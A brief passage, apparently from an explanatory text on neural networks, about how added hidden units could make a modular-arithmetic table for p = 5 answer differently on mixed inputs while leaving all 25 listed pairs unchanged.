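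A designer could also make a table imitate a rule between the listed inputs. Three more hidden units would make the table for p = 5 answer 3 to the mixture of a = 1 and a = 3, and their effects would cancel on all 25 listed pairs. In a network trained only on the listed pairs, this imitation would be a coincidence, because the answers in between don't affect training.
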